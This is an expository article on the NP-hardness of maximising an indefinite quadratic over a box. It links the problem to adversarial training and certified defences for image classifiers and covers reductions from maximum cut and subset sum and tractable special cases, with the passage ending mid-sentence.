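# Maximising an indefinite quadratic over a box: why it is NP-hard, and the relaxations adversarial defences use instead

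## The worst-case quadratic inside adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. In image classification, the difference can be invisible to a person. Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains the model on such inputs. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the model then trains on the changed image instead of the original. If a quadratic function approximates the loss near the image, this search becomes the problem of maximising a quadratic over a box. That problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method can solve every case of it, so defences estimate the maximum from below or from above.

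### The min-max objective and the box

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. Let θ be the network's weights, x an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation that the attacker adds to x, and ℓ the loss. The defender solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ],

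where E is the average over the data and S is the set of perturbations open to the attacker. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation in S that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this largest loss is small. Only the inner problem matters from here on, so θ and y drop out of the notation and the loss is simply ℓ(x + δ).

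Work on image classifiers usually takes S to be the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of every δ whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε. In two dimensions this set is a square with sides of length 2ε, in three a cube, and for a 32 × 32 colour image a box with 3,072 dimensions. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, however much the others change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated this limit by the precision of digital images. A format with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not react to changes that small.

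### The first-order answer

Suppose first that the loss is nearly linear around x. With g for the gradient of the loss at x (the list of slopes, one per coordinate), the attacker maximises

ℓ(x) + gᵀδ = ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Each term gᵢδᵢ involves one coordinate only, and within the box it is at most ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. All the terms can reach their limits at once, so the maximum is

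ℓ(x) + ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. The perturbation that attains it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, and it costs a single gradient computation.

The formula also shows why imperceptible changes do so much damage. If the slopes have average size m, the loss rises by εmd, which grows with the number of pixels d even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The sign step gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss rises or falls steadily with a weighted sum of the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rose to 99%.

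### The quadratic model

The next approximation keeps the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

q(δ) = ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

The Hessian H is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how fast the slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. A diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along one axis. An off-diagonal entry measures an interaction, because the pair i, j contributes Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ to q. If the entry is positive, the pair raises the loss when both coordinates move in the same direction. If it is negative, the pair raises the loss when they move in opposite directions. The attacker can no longer choose each coordinate separately, and a change that increases one pair's contribution may reduce another's. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) posed this maximisation over the box for a defence.

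How hard it is to maximise q over the box depends on the shape of q. Two variables are enough to show the possibilities, and we take ε = 1, so the box is a square.

- A concave quadratic such as −δ₁² − δ₂² is a dome. It has no false summits, and an attacker who keeps climbing reaches the top.
- A convex quadratic such as δ₁² + δ₂² is a bowl. Its highest points over the square are at the corners, and climbing can end at the wrong one. Tilt the bowl by adding 0.5δ₁ and the two corners with δ₁ = 1 have height 2.5, while the two with δ₁ = −1 have height 1.5 and yet are higher than everything near them.
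- An indefinite quadratic such as δ₁² − δ₂² is a saddle, which curves up in one direction and down in another. Here the maximum lies in the middle of an edge, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

The eigenvalues of H are the quadratic's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. In any dimension, the quadratic is concave if no eigenvalue is positive, convex if none is negative (H is then positive semidefinite), and indefinite if some are positive and others negative.

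Real networks produce more than one of these shapes. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) proves that H is positive semidefinite for a network with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and cross-entropy loss. Such a network is linear around almost every input, so all the curvature comes from the loss, which is convex in the network's outputs. With smooth activations, the network itself also contributes curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the Hessian of a two-layer network's output, which depends directly on the activation's second derivative. The weights can make these contributions positive or negative, so we should expect H to be indefinite. A positive semidefinite H does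 not make maximisation easy either, as the tilted bowl shows.

### A three-variable example

A small indefinite quadratic will serve as a test case for every bound:

f(δ) = −2δ₁δ₂ − δ₁δ₃ − δ₂δ₃, on the box with ε = 1.

The quadratic has no constant or gradient term, so it can be written as ½δᵀHδ, where the Hessian H has rows (0, −2, −1), (−2, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, 0). One eigenvalue of H is 2, with eigenvector (1, −1, 0). The other two are the roots of λ² + 2λ − 2 = 0, which are −1 ± √3, or about 0.73 and −2.73.

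Because f has no squared terms, it is linear in each coordinate when the other two are fixed. Moving each coordinate in turn to the better end of its interval never lowers f, so some corner of the box attains the maximum. The box has eight corners, but f(−δ) = f(δ), so only four need checking.

| Corner (same value at its negative) | f |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −4 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 2 |
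| (1, −1, −1) | 2 |

The maximum is 2. Each pair of coordinates adds to f when its members have opposite signs, and the total would be 4 if all three pairs did. But with only two signs available, at least two of the three coordinates must share one. The loss is smallest when that pair has weight 1, which lowers the total from 4 to 2. The first-order estimate, ε‖g‖₁, is 0 because the gradient g is zero at δ = 0.

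### What "NP-hard" means

Checking every corner settles the example in a minute, but a 3,072-dimensional box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of its input, up to a constant factor. Checking all 2^d corners takes longer than that. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers. NP is the class for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does some corner give f a value of at least 2?" is in NP because such a corner serves as the proof, which can be checked by computing f there. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. NP-hardness is a property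 of a whole family of instances, many of which may be easy, as the example is.

### Attacks bound from below, relaxations from above

An attack produces a particular δ inside the box. The loss at that δ cannot exceed the maximum, so every attack gives a lower bound on the maximum. A relaxation gives an upper bound. It replaces the problem with an easier one whose optimum is never below the true maximum, usually by admitting more candidates. In the example, one could replace the products δ₁δ₂, δ₁δ₃ and δ₂δ₃ with three unrelated numbers between −1 and 1. Every δ in the box yields three such numbers, so the easier problem excludes no δ. Its optimum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is a valid upper bound but twice the true maximum. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) classifies training methods by whether they minimise a lower bound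 on the worst-case loss, as adversarial training does, or an upper bound, as certified training does.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It repeats the sign step in small moves:

1. Pick a random starting point δ in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every coordinate of δ by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
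4. Project back onto the box: reset any coordinate above ε to ε, and any below −ε to −ε.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

On the three-variable example with α = 0.5, a run from (0.5, 0.1, −0.4) starts at f = 0.14. The first step takes it to (1, −0.4, −0.9), where f = 1.34. The second step overshoots the box in two coordinates, and projection brings the run back to (1, −0.9, −1), where f = 1.9. The third reaches the maximum at the corner (1, −1, −1). But if δ₁ and δ₂ start exactly equal, their gradient entries are also equal, so they stay equal throughout the run and f never exceeds 0.5. A random start avoids this problem here, but in a larger problem, runs from a sizeable share of the box may end at an inferior corner, as on the tilted bowl. Attackers therefore often restart PGD several times and keep the best result.

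To see how much this matters for neural networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that more restarts of the same method would not increase the loss much. It is weaker evidence that these losses are close to the true maximum, since every run may have missed the same peak. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much larger loss may exist.

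Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It can only overstate true robustness, because the attack may miss perturbations that work. One of Mądry's networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps, all with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had looked reliable lost much of their robust accuracy when evaluators used AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of different attacks, and that some defences merely hide the gradients that an attack follows. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which an upper bound proves that no perturbation in the box changes the answer, can only understate robustness.

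Most adversarial training uses only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls adversarial training the most widely used strategy for robustness and notes that the perturbation generally comes from FGSM or PGD. These attacks need no relaxation and can be run even though the quadratic problem is NP-hard, but they don't guarantee that the perturbation they find is close to the worst case. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, bound the loss by a quadratic in the change of the network's outputs, but they evaluate it at a perturbation found by an ordinary attack. Despite the method's name, this bounds the loss only at that perturbation, not over the whole box.

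### A bound on the quadratic is not a bound on the loss

The quadratic q is a Taylor expansion of the loss, and the loss may exceed it anywhere away from x, so an upper bound on q may not be an upper bound on the loss. An attacker who maximises q can still get a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss by evaluating the real network's loss at the resulting x + δ.

The quadratic model is least accurate where the classifier is confident. Consider the one-coordinate loss ln(1 + e^(10δ − 5)) on the box with ε = 1. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.007, the slope 0.067 and the second derivative 0.66, so the quadratic model peaks at δ = 1 with a value of about 0.41. The true loss there is 5.01. Even an upper bound that exactly matched the quadratic's maximum would be too low by a factor of twelve. Ma and colleagues report the same weakness in their own regulariser. In logistic regression the Hessian nearly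 vanishes wherever the classifier is confident, and the resulting estimate of the loss at a perturbed input is badly wrong.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. For these classifiers, the attacker's problem is exactly to optimise a quadratic over the box. For any other network, a guarantee needs a bound on the curvature across the whole box, which the Hessian at x does not give. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves such bounds for deep networks with differentiable activations.

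## Why maximising the quadratic over a box is NP-hard

For a large class of quadratics, the maximum is attained at some corner of the box, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each coordinate. Maximum cut, a graph problem that Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972, involves the same kind of choice, so a fast algorithm for the box problem would also solve maximum cut.

### The corner lemma

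Fix every coordinate of δ except δᵢ. The quadratic model becomes a function of one variable,

½Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + bᵢδᵢ + cᵢ,

where bᵢ and cᵢ depend only on the other coordinates. If Hᵢᵢ ≥ 0, this function is convex (a straight line counts), and its largest value between −ε and ε occurs at one of the two ends. Now take any maximiser of q over the box and move δᵢ to the better end. The value cannot fall, so the new point is also a maximiser. Repeating the move for each coordinate with a nonnegative diagonal entry proves the corner lemma: some maximiser has δᵢ = ±ε for every i with Hᵢᵢ ≥ 0.

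*Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (Del Pia and Khajavirad, 2026) uses the lemma in its minimisation form, where the coefficients of the square terms must be zero or negative. Most papers in this literature state the problem as a minimisation. Multiplying the objective by −1 converts it to a maximisation and flips the sign of every eigenvalue, so a "negative eigenvalue" in those papers is a positive eigenvalue of H here.

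The lemma holds under a weaker condition than convexity. The standard Bauer maximum principle guarantees that a convex function on a box attains its maximum at a corner, but it does not cover the three-variable example, which is indefinite. That example is linear in each coordinate, which is enough for the lemma. *Stiefel optimization is NP-hard* (2025) makes the same point about its reduction from maximum cut to a problem over a box, which also uses a nonconvex quadratic.

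When every diagonal entry of H is nonnegative, substituting δ = εs turns the box problem into a Boolean quadratic program, which maximises εgᵀs + ½ε²sᵀHs over vectors s with entries ±1. Conversely, every Boolean quadratic program can be written as a box problem. Since sᵢ² = 1, the diagonal entries add only a constant to the objective, so one can set them to zero, correct the constant, and apply the lemma.

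The equivalence can fail when a diagonal entry is negative. On the interval from −1 to 1, δ₁ − δ₁² reaches its maximum of 1/4 at δ₁ = 1/2, while the two ends give 0 and −2. An algorithm that searches only the corners would miss the worst case and return a value too low to be an upper bound. The box problem can even be harder than the Boolean problem with the same objective. Del Pia and Khajavirad give sparse quadratics, with integer coefficients no larger than 5 in absolute value, for which the Boolean problem can be solved in polynomial time but the box problem is NP-hard.

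### The reduction from maximum cut

An instance of maximum cut is a graph with a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 on each edge. The task is to split the vertices into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between the groups is largest. Give vertex i the label sᵢ = 1 if it goes into one group and −1 if it goes into the other. The expression (1 − sᵢsⱼ)/2 equals 1 when i and j are in different groups and 0 when they are together. The weight of the cut is therefore

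Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − sᵢsⱼ)/2,

summed over the edges, a formula that Caprara, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness of some optimization problems over correlation polyhedra*, also use.

Now let the labels take any value between −1 and 1. This gives a quadratic over the box with ε = 1,

C(δ) = Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − δᵢδⱼ)/2.

C has no squared terms, so its Hessian has a zero diagonal, and by the corner lemma C attains its maximum over the box at a corner. The values of C at the corners are exactly the weights of the cuts, so this maximum equals the maximum cut. (For another ε, divide each product δᵢδⱼ by ε².) Writing C down takes one number per edge, so the translation is fast. A polynomial-time algorithm for the box problem would therefore solve maximum cut in polynomial time, so the box problem is NP-hard.

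The solver need not return a corner. In the three-variable example, f(1, −1, t) = 2 − t + t = 2 for every t, so a solver might return (1, −1, 0.3). Moving each coordinate in turn to whichever endpoint gives the larger value of f recovers a cut of the same weight.

The Hessian of C is indefinite whenever the graph has an edge of positive weight. Its trace is zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. A nonzero symmetric matrix has a nonzero eigenvalue, so the Hessian must have eigenvalues of both signs. The problem is hard even without large or finely tuned numbers, because maximum cut is NP-hard even when every edge has weight 1, and the Hessian then contains only the entries 0 and −1/2.

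In this setting, the three-variable example is a triangle. The edge between vertices 1 and 2 has weight 2, and the other two edges each have weight 1. The total weight is 4, so C(δ) = (4 + f(δ))/2.

| Corner | Edges cut | Cut weight | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | none | 0 | −4 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1–3, 2–3 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1–2, 2–3 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 1–2, 1–3 | 3 | 2 |

The maximum cut of 3 corresponds to the maximum f = 2.

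### Convex quadratics are hard too

It is tempting to blame indefiniteness for the hardness, since the Hessian in the reduction is always indefinite. But maximum cut also has a convex form. The Laplacian L of a weighted graph is the matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the total weight of the edges at vertex i and whose off-diagonal entries are −wᵢⱼ. It satisfies

δᵀLδ = Σ wᵢⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ)²,

which is never negative, so L is positive semidefinite. At a corner of the box with ε = 1, the square (δᵢ − δⱼ)² is 4 for an edge that the cut separates and 0 for any other. The maximum of ¼δᵀLδ over the box is therefore the maximum cut again. For the triangle, L has rows (3, −2, −1), (−2, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 2) and eigenvalues 0, 3 and 5. At (1, −1, 1) the quadratic equals (8 + 0 + 4)/4 = 3.

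The functions C and ¼δᵀLδ agree at every corner but differ inside the box. For the triangle, C is 2 at the centre and ¼δᵀLδ is 0. More generally, adding a multiple of δᵢ² − 1 to the objective changes its eigenvalues but not its values at the corners, so the same Boolean problem can be written with either an indefinite or a convex quadratic.

Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues note in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) that the positive semidefinite case is hard. They studied rounding errors in a network's weights, which also lie in a box, and controlled only the first-order term. The convex case also matters for adversarial training, because Singla and colleagues proved that the Hessian is positive semidefinite for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. Its diagonal is then nonnegative, so maximising the quadratic model over the box is a Boolean quadratic program.

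Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method can maximise a concave quadratic in polynomial time under any linear constraints. Pardalos and Vavasis (1991) proved in *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard* that maximising a quadratic under linear constraints is NP-hard even if it has only one positive eigenvalue. The title refers to a negative eigenvalue because the paper treats minimisation, which reverses the sign.

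That theorem should be applied to an attack with care, because its proof uses a rank-one matrix, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and a feasible set with many linear constraints besides the bounds on the variables. In *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints*, Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019) solve the box problem in polynomial time for any fixed rank, including rank one. They also write that one positive eigenvalue is enough to make the box problem hard. The two results are compatible because a matrix with one positive eigenvalue can have any number of negative ones, so its rank need not be fixed.

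A penalty argument shows how to get from the polytope to the box:

1. Turn each linear inequality into an equation by adding a variable for the unused slack, which has a bounded range of its own.
2. Drop each equation aᵀδ = b and subtract M(aᵀδ − b)² from the objective instead.
3. Choose M so large that breaking an equation can never gain enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". A number with polynomially many digits is enough.
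4. Rescale the variables so that they all have the same range.

The subtracted squares are concave, so they cannot create a second positive eigenvalue, though they usually create many negative ones. Maximising a quadratic over a box is therefore NP-hard even with only one positive eigenvalue, provided the rank may grow with the dimension.

### Older proofs, and membership in NP

In 1974, Sartaj Sahni published the first proof that quadratic programming is NP-hard. The proof reduces subset sum to quadratic programming. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the given positive integers d₁, …, dₙ add up to a target d₀. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs*, describe the proof's feasible set as a box, while Moré and Vavasis, in *Concave knapsack problems*, attribute to Sahni an argument that has one linear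 equation in addition to bounds on the variables.

Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming*, leave no such doubt. They minimise

(Σ dⱼyⱼ − d₀)² + Σ yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) over 0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ 1.

Neither part can be negative. The second part is zero only if every yⱼ is 0 or 1, and the first is zero only if the chosen numbers sum to d₀. The minimum is therefore zero exactly when subset sum has a solution. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the point (1, 1, 0) gives zero if the target is 8, but no point gives zero if the target is 7.

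This proof needs no corner lemma, but its result is weaker than the one from maximum cut. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, since one can tabulate all the sums when the numbers are small. Maximum cut is hard even with unit weights, so the box problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even when its coefficients are small, unless P = NP.

A hardness proof also leaves open whether the problem is harder than everything in NP. If q reaches the value v at a corner of the box, that corner is a short proof that it does, but a maximiser inside the box could in principle need coordinates too long to write down. Vavasis ruled this out in 1990 by showing, as Fearnley and colleagues recount, that there is always an optimal solution with polynomially many digits. This holds on a box because, once one knows which coordinates sit at which end of their range, the others solve a system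 of linear equations. The question "does q reach the value v somewhere in the box?" is therefore in NP as well as NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

### Local maxima and stationary points

An attacker who cannot find the global maximum might settle for a local one, a point that no nearby point in the box beats. Murty and Kabadi (1987) and Pardalos and Schnitger (1988) proved that even recognising such a point can be hard. Murty and Kabadi ask whether the origin is a local minimum of xᵀDx over the box 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1. The gradient there is zero, so the answer depends on D. The origin is a corner, so only directions with no negative coordinate lead into the box. Deciding whether one of these directions makes xᵀDx negative is NP-complete. If every direction were allowed, it would be enough to check whether D is positive semidefinite, which takes about n³ steps.

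This result depends on the gradient vanishing. If the derivative at a corner is strictly negative along every edge leading away from it, the linear terms dominate nearby and the corner is a local maximum. Computing the gradient once is enough to check this condition, which will often hold when an attacker's PGD run ends at a corner.

Even if it is hard to check whether a given point is a local optimum, finding one could still be easy, since some local optima might be easy to verify. Pardalos and Vavasis listed the question of how hard it is to find one among seven open problems in 1992, and *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) answered it. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimiser of a quadratic in n variables over a polytope, or even a point within distance cⁿ of one, for any constant c. The feasible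 set in their proof is the set of points with x ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + xₙ at most 3cⁿ√n, rounded up to an integer. This set is a simplex, so the theorem as stated does not settle the case of a box.

The proof can be adapted to a box, however. Ahmadi and Zhang construct a quadratic from a graph and a number r. If the graph has no set of r vertices without an edge between them, the origin is the quadratic's only local minimiser over the unbounded region x ≥ 0. If the graph has such a set, the quadratic has no local minimiser over that region. When the same quadratic is restricted to the box 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, the origin is still the only local minimiser in the first case, because moving any other point towards the origin lowers the quadratic. In the second case, every local minimiser has some coordinate equal to 1, as otherwise it would also be a local minimiser over x ≥ 0. A local minimiser over the box,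 or any point less than 1/2 away from one, is therefore enough to decide whether the graph has the set, which is an NP-hard problem. Qiu and Yıldırım (2023), in *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs*, state without proof that approximating a local minimiser over a box is NP-hard, and this argument supports their claim.

PGD stops at Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points, which need not be local maxima. At a KKT point, the derivative is zero for a coordinate inside its interval, at least zero at the upper end and at most zero at the lower end, so moving a coordinate within its interval gives no first-order gain. Such a point can be a poor solution, as in the three-variable example, where the centre of the box is a KKT point with f = 0.

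A KKT point always exists and is easy to check, so finding one is probably not NP-hard. Fearnley and colleagues prove that finding one on the box is complete for the class CLS, which contains the search problems whose solutions must exist both by a fixed-point argument and because repeated local improvement has to end. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS-complete problems. The result concerns exact solutions, or ones with exponentially small error. A known algorithm finds approximate KKT points in time roughly inversely proportional to the permitted error, so the theorem is no obstacle to ordinary attacks.

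Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, show that finding a KKT point remains CLS-complete when all coefficients are small integers. It becomes easy if the quadratic also has no square terms, because one can start at any corner and flip single coordinates until no flip increases the objective. In maximum cut with unit weights, each such flip adds at least one edge to the cut, so the number of flips is at most the number of edges, but the final cut may be smaller than the maximum.

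### Does the hardness reach neural networks?

The reduction may choose any quadratic it likes, whereas a defence meets only the quadratics that its network produces. For the quadratic classifiers of Awasthi and colleagues there is no difference. For neural networks, a small construction closes the gap. Take the function

Σ wᵢⱼ|δᵢ − δⱼ|.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), a network with one hidden layer and two ReLU units per edge can compute the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges exactly. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where each edge in the cut contributes 2εwᵢⱼ. The network's largest output over the box is therefore 2ε times the maximum cut. For the triangle with ε = 1, that output is 6.

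Smooth networks can also produce these hard quadratics. If softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ), replaces ReLU(t) in the same network, the output has gradient zero and Hessian ½L at δ = 0. The quadratic model is then a constant plus ¼δᵀLδ, the convex form of maximum cut. Applying a logistic loss to the output only rescales this Hessian, because the output's gradient is zero.

For ReLU networks, the usual reference is *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced a verification algorithm of that name and stated that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfying given linear constraints produces an output that also satisfies given linear constraints. Checking whether any perturbation in a box leads to a wrong class is one instance.

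Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of its proof:

- To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues offered the input itself as the proof of a "yes", without showing that its coordinates have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead list which ReLU units are active. Given that list, the network is linear and a linear program decides the question.
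- To show hardness, Katz and colleagues translated logical formulas into networks, with a small subnetwork meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. It let other values through. The replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this half in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that one hidden layer and a single output are enough for hardness. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the NP membership result to every piecewise linear activation and proves hardness for networks with only ReLU activations.

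High input dimension, which produces the 2^d corners, is not necessary for hardness either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. A quadratic in one variable is trivial to maximise by comparing its values at the two ends and at the point where the slope is zero. A deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces on one interval, but the quadratic model at x retains none of that complexity.

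All these proofs choose the weights by hand, and training might avoid such weights. Sälzer and Lange reply that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, but a network can meet them and still be easy to verify. *Reluplex* proved several properties of networks designed to run on board aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives a stronger reply. It tests whether the hard cases depend on exact weights by adding independent random noise to every parameter. According to the summary in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), no exact method then runs in polynomial time even on average over the noise, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Slight random changes to the weights therefore don't remove the hardness. However, the noise is added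 to weights that an adversary chose, and the theorem doesn't establish how often gradient descent ends up near them.

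## How to tell whether a given quadratic is an easy case

NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works for every quadratic, but a given quadratic may have structure that makes its maximum easy to compute. Most tests for such structure take no more time than an eigenvalue decomposition of H, roughly d³ steps for d coordinates, so they are worth running before settling for a bound.

The quickest test compares each entry of the gradient with the matching row of H. The slope of q along coordinate i is gᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, and inside the box the sum is at most ε Σⱼ |Hᵢⱼ| in absolute value. If |gᵢ| is at least that large, the slope never changes sign, so the best δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ whatever the values of the other coordinates, and coordinate i can be fixed there. If every coordinate passes this test, the fast gradient sign step maximises the quadratic model over the box. When no gᵢ is zero,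 every coordinate passes once ε is small enough.

### Concave and nearly concave quadratics

If H has no positive eigenvalue, q is concave and the ellipsoid method finds its maximum in polynomial time.

Del Pia and Khajavirad quote a result of Khajavirad that extends this case slightly. It applies when fixing any κ coordinates leaves a concave quadratic in the others. If q is not concave, no maximiser lies strictly inside the box, so some coordinate is at an end of its interval. The algorithm tries every coordinate at each end, then repeats the argument on the rest. Once κ coordinates are fixed, the remaining problem is concave. For fixed κ, the number of combinations to try is polynomial in the number of coordinates, but with κ = 3 and 3,072 coordinates there are already 39 billion concave problems to solve.

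### Couplings that can all agree

Suppose every off-diagonal entry of H is nonnegative, so that each pair of coordinates gains by moving in the same direction, and no diagonal entry is negative. By the corner lemma, the attacker only has to choose signs. Compared with an ideal in which every term reaches its limit, two costs arise:

- a pair i, j with opposite signs loses 2ε²Hᵢⱼ;
- a coordinate whose sign opposes its gradient entry loses 2ε|gᵢ|.

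Minimising the total loss is a minimum-cut problem. We add two vertices to the graph of couplings, one for "+" and one for "−", and connect each coordinate to the one that matches the sign of its gradient. The minimum cut is the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal separates "+" from "−". Network-flow algorithms find it in polynomial time, whereas maximum cut is NP-hard. In Del Pia and Khajavirad's minimisation form, the same condition requires the off-diagonal coefficients to be zero or negative.

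A quadratic is also an easy case if flipping the signs of some coordinates makes every coupling nonnegative, because replacing δᵢ by −δᵢ leaves the box unchanged and reverses the sign of every coupling that involves i. Such a set of flips exists exactly when the coordinates can be coloured with two colours so that positive couplings join equal colours and negative couplings join different ones. Checking this takes one pass through the graph. The three-variable example fails because its three coordinates would all need different colours.

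### Low rank

A Hessian of low rank responds to only a few combinations of the coordinates. Hladík and colleagues turn this into an exact algorithm for a matrix of rank R:

1. Add a coordinate fixed at 1, so that the gradient term becomes part of the quadratic form. This raises the rank by at most 2.
2. Factor the matrix as UᵀV, where U and V have R rows each. The quadratic form is then the product of Uδ and Vδ, so it depends on δ only through 2R numbers.
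3. As δ ranges over the box, these numbers fill a zonotope, the image of the box under a linear map. The box has 3^d faces of all dimensions, but the zonotope has only about d^(2R − 1).
4. On each face, solve a linear program to find a point where the quadratic is stationary along that face. All such points on one face have the same value, and the largest value over all faces is the maximum.

The algorithm solves on the order of d^(2R − 1) linear programs without a gradient term and d^(2R + 1) with one, where R is the rank of the original matrix. It must also keep all the faces in memory. A nonsymmetric matrix can sometimes represent the same quadratic at lower rank. If the original matrix has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, the smallest achievable rank is the larger of p and q rather than their sum. For the three-variable example, this reduces the rank from 3 to 2.

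### Forests and treewidth

The interaction graph has one vertex per coordinate and an edge between i and j whenever Hᵢⱼ ≠ 0. If the graph is a forest (has no cycles), Del Pia and Khajavirad's algorithm finds the exact maximum in O(d²) arithmetic operations, whatever the signs of the entries of H.

Their algorithm works from the leaves of each tree to a chosen root. For a coordinate v whose parent has the value t, let μᵥ(t) be the most that v and everything below it can add to the objective. Once the children's functions are known, computing μᵥ only requires maximising over the single variable δᵥ. In the maximisation form used here, μᵥ is convex and consists of quadratic pieces. Del Pia and Khajavirad prove that the numbers of pieces add rather than multiply where branches meet, so a subtree with m vertices produces at most 2m + 1 pieces.

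A variant of the three-variable example shows the method at work. Drop the coupling between coordinates 2 and 3, and give coordinate 3 some negative curvature:

−2δ₁δ₂ − δ₁δ₃ − δ₃², with ε = 1.

With coordinate 1 as the root and t as its value, coordinate 2 can add up to 2|t|, and coordinate 3 can add up to t²/4, by taking the value −t/2. The total 2|t| + t²/4 is largest at t = ±1, where it equals 2.25. One maximiser is (1, −1, −½), which is not a corner of the box.

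Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a forest. It is defined by covering the graph with overlapping groups of vertices and arranging the groups in a tree, so that every edge lies inside some group and the groups containing any given vertex form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups and tree are chosen to make that size as small as possible. A forest with at least one edge has treewidth 1, a cycle has treewidth 2, and a complete graph on d vertices has treewidth d − 1.

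The Boolean problem stays easy as long as the treewidth is bounded, because an algorithm can tabulate every combination of signs within each group and pass the table on to the next. For the box problem, Del Pia and Khajavirad prove NP-hardness already at treewidth two. A simple version of their construction is another reduction from subset sum. For positive integers a₁, …, aₙ with sum U and a target T, the problem is to minimise

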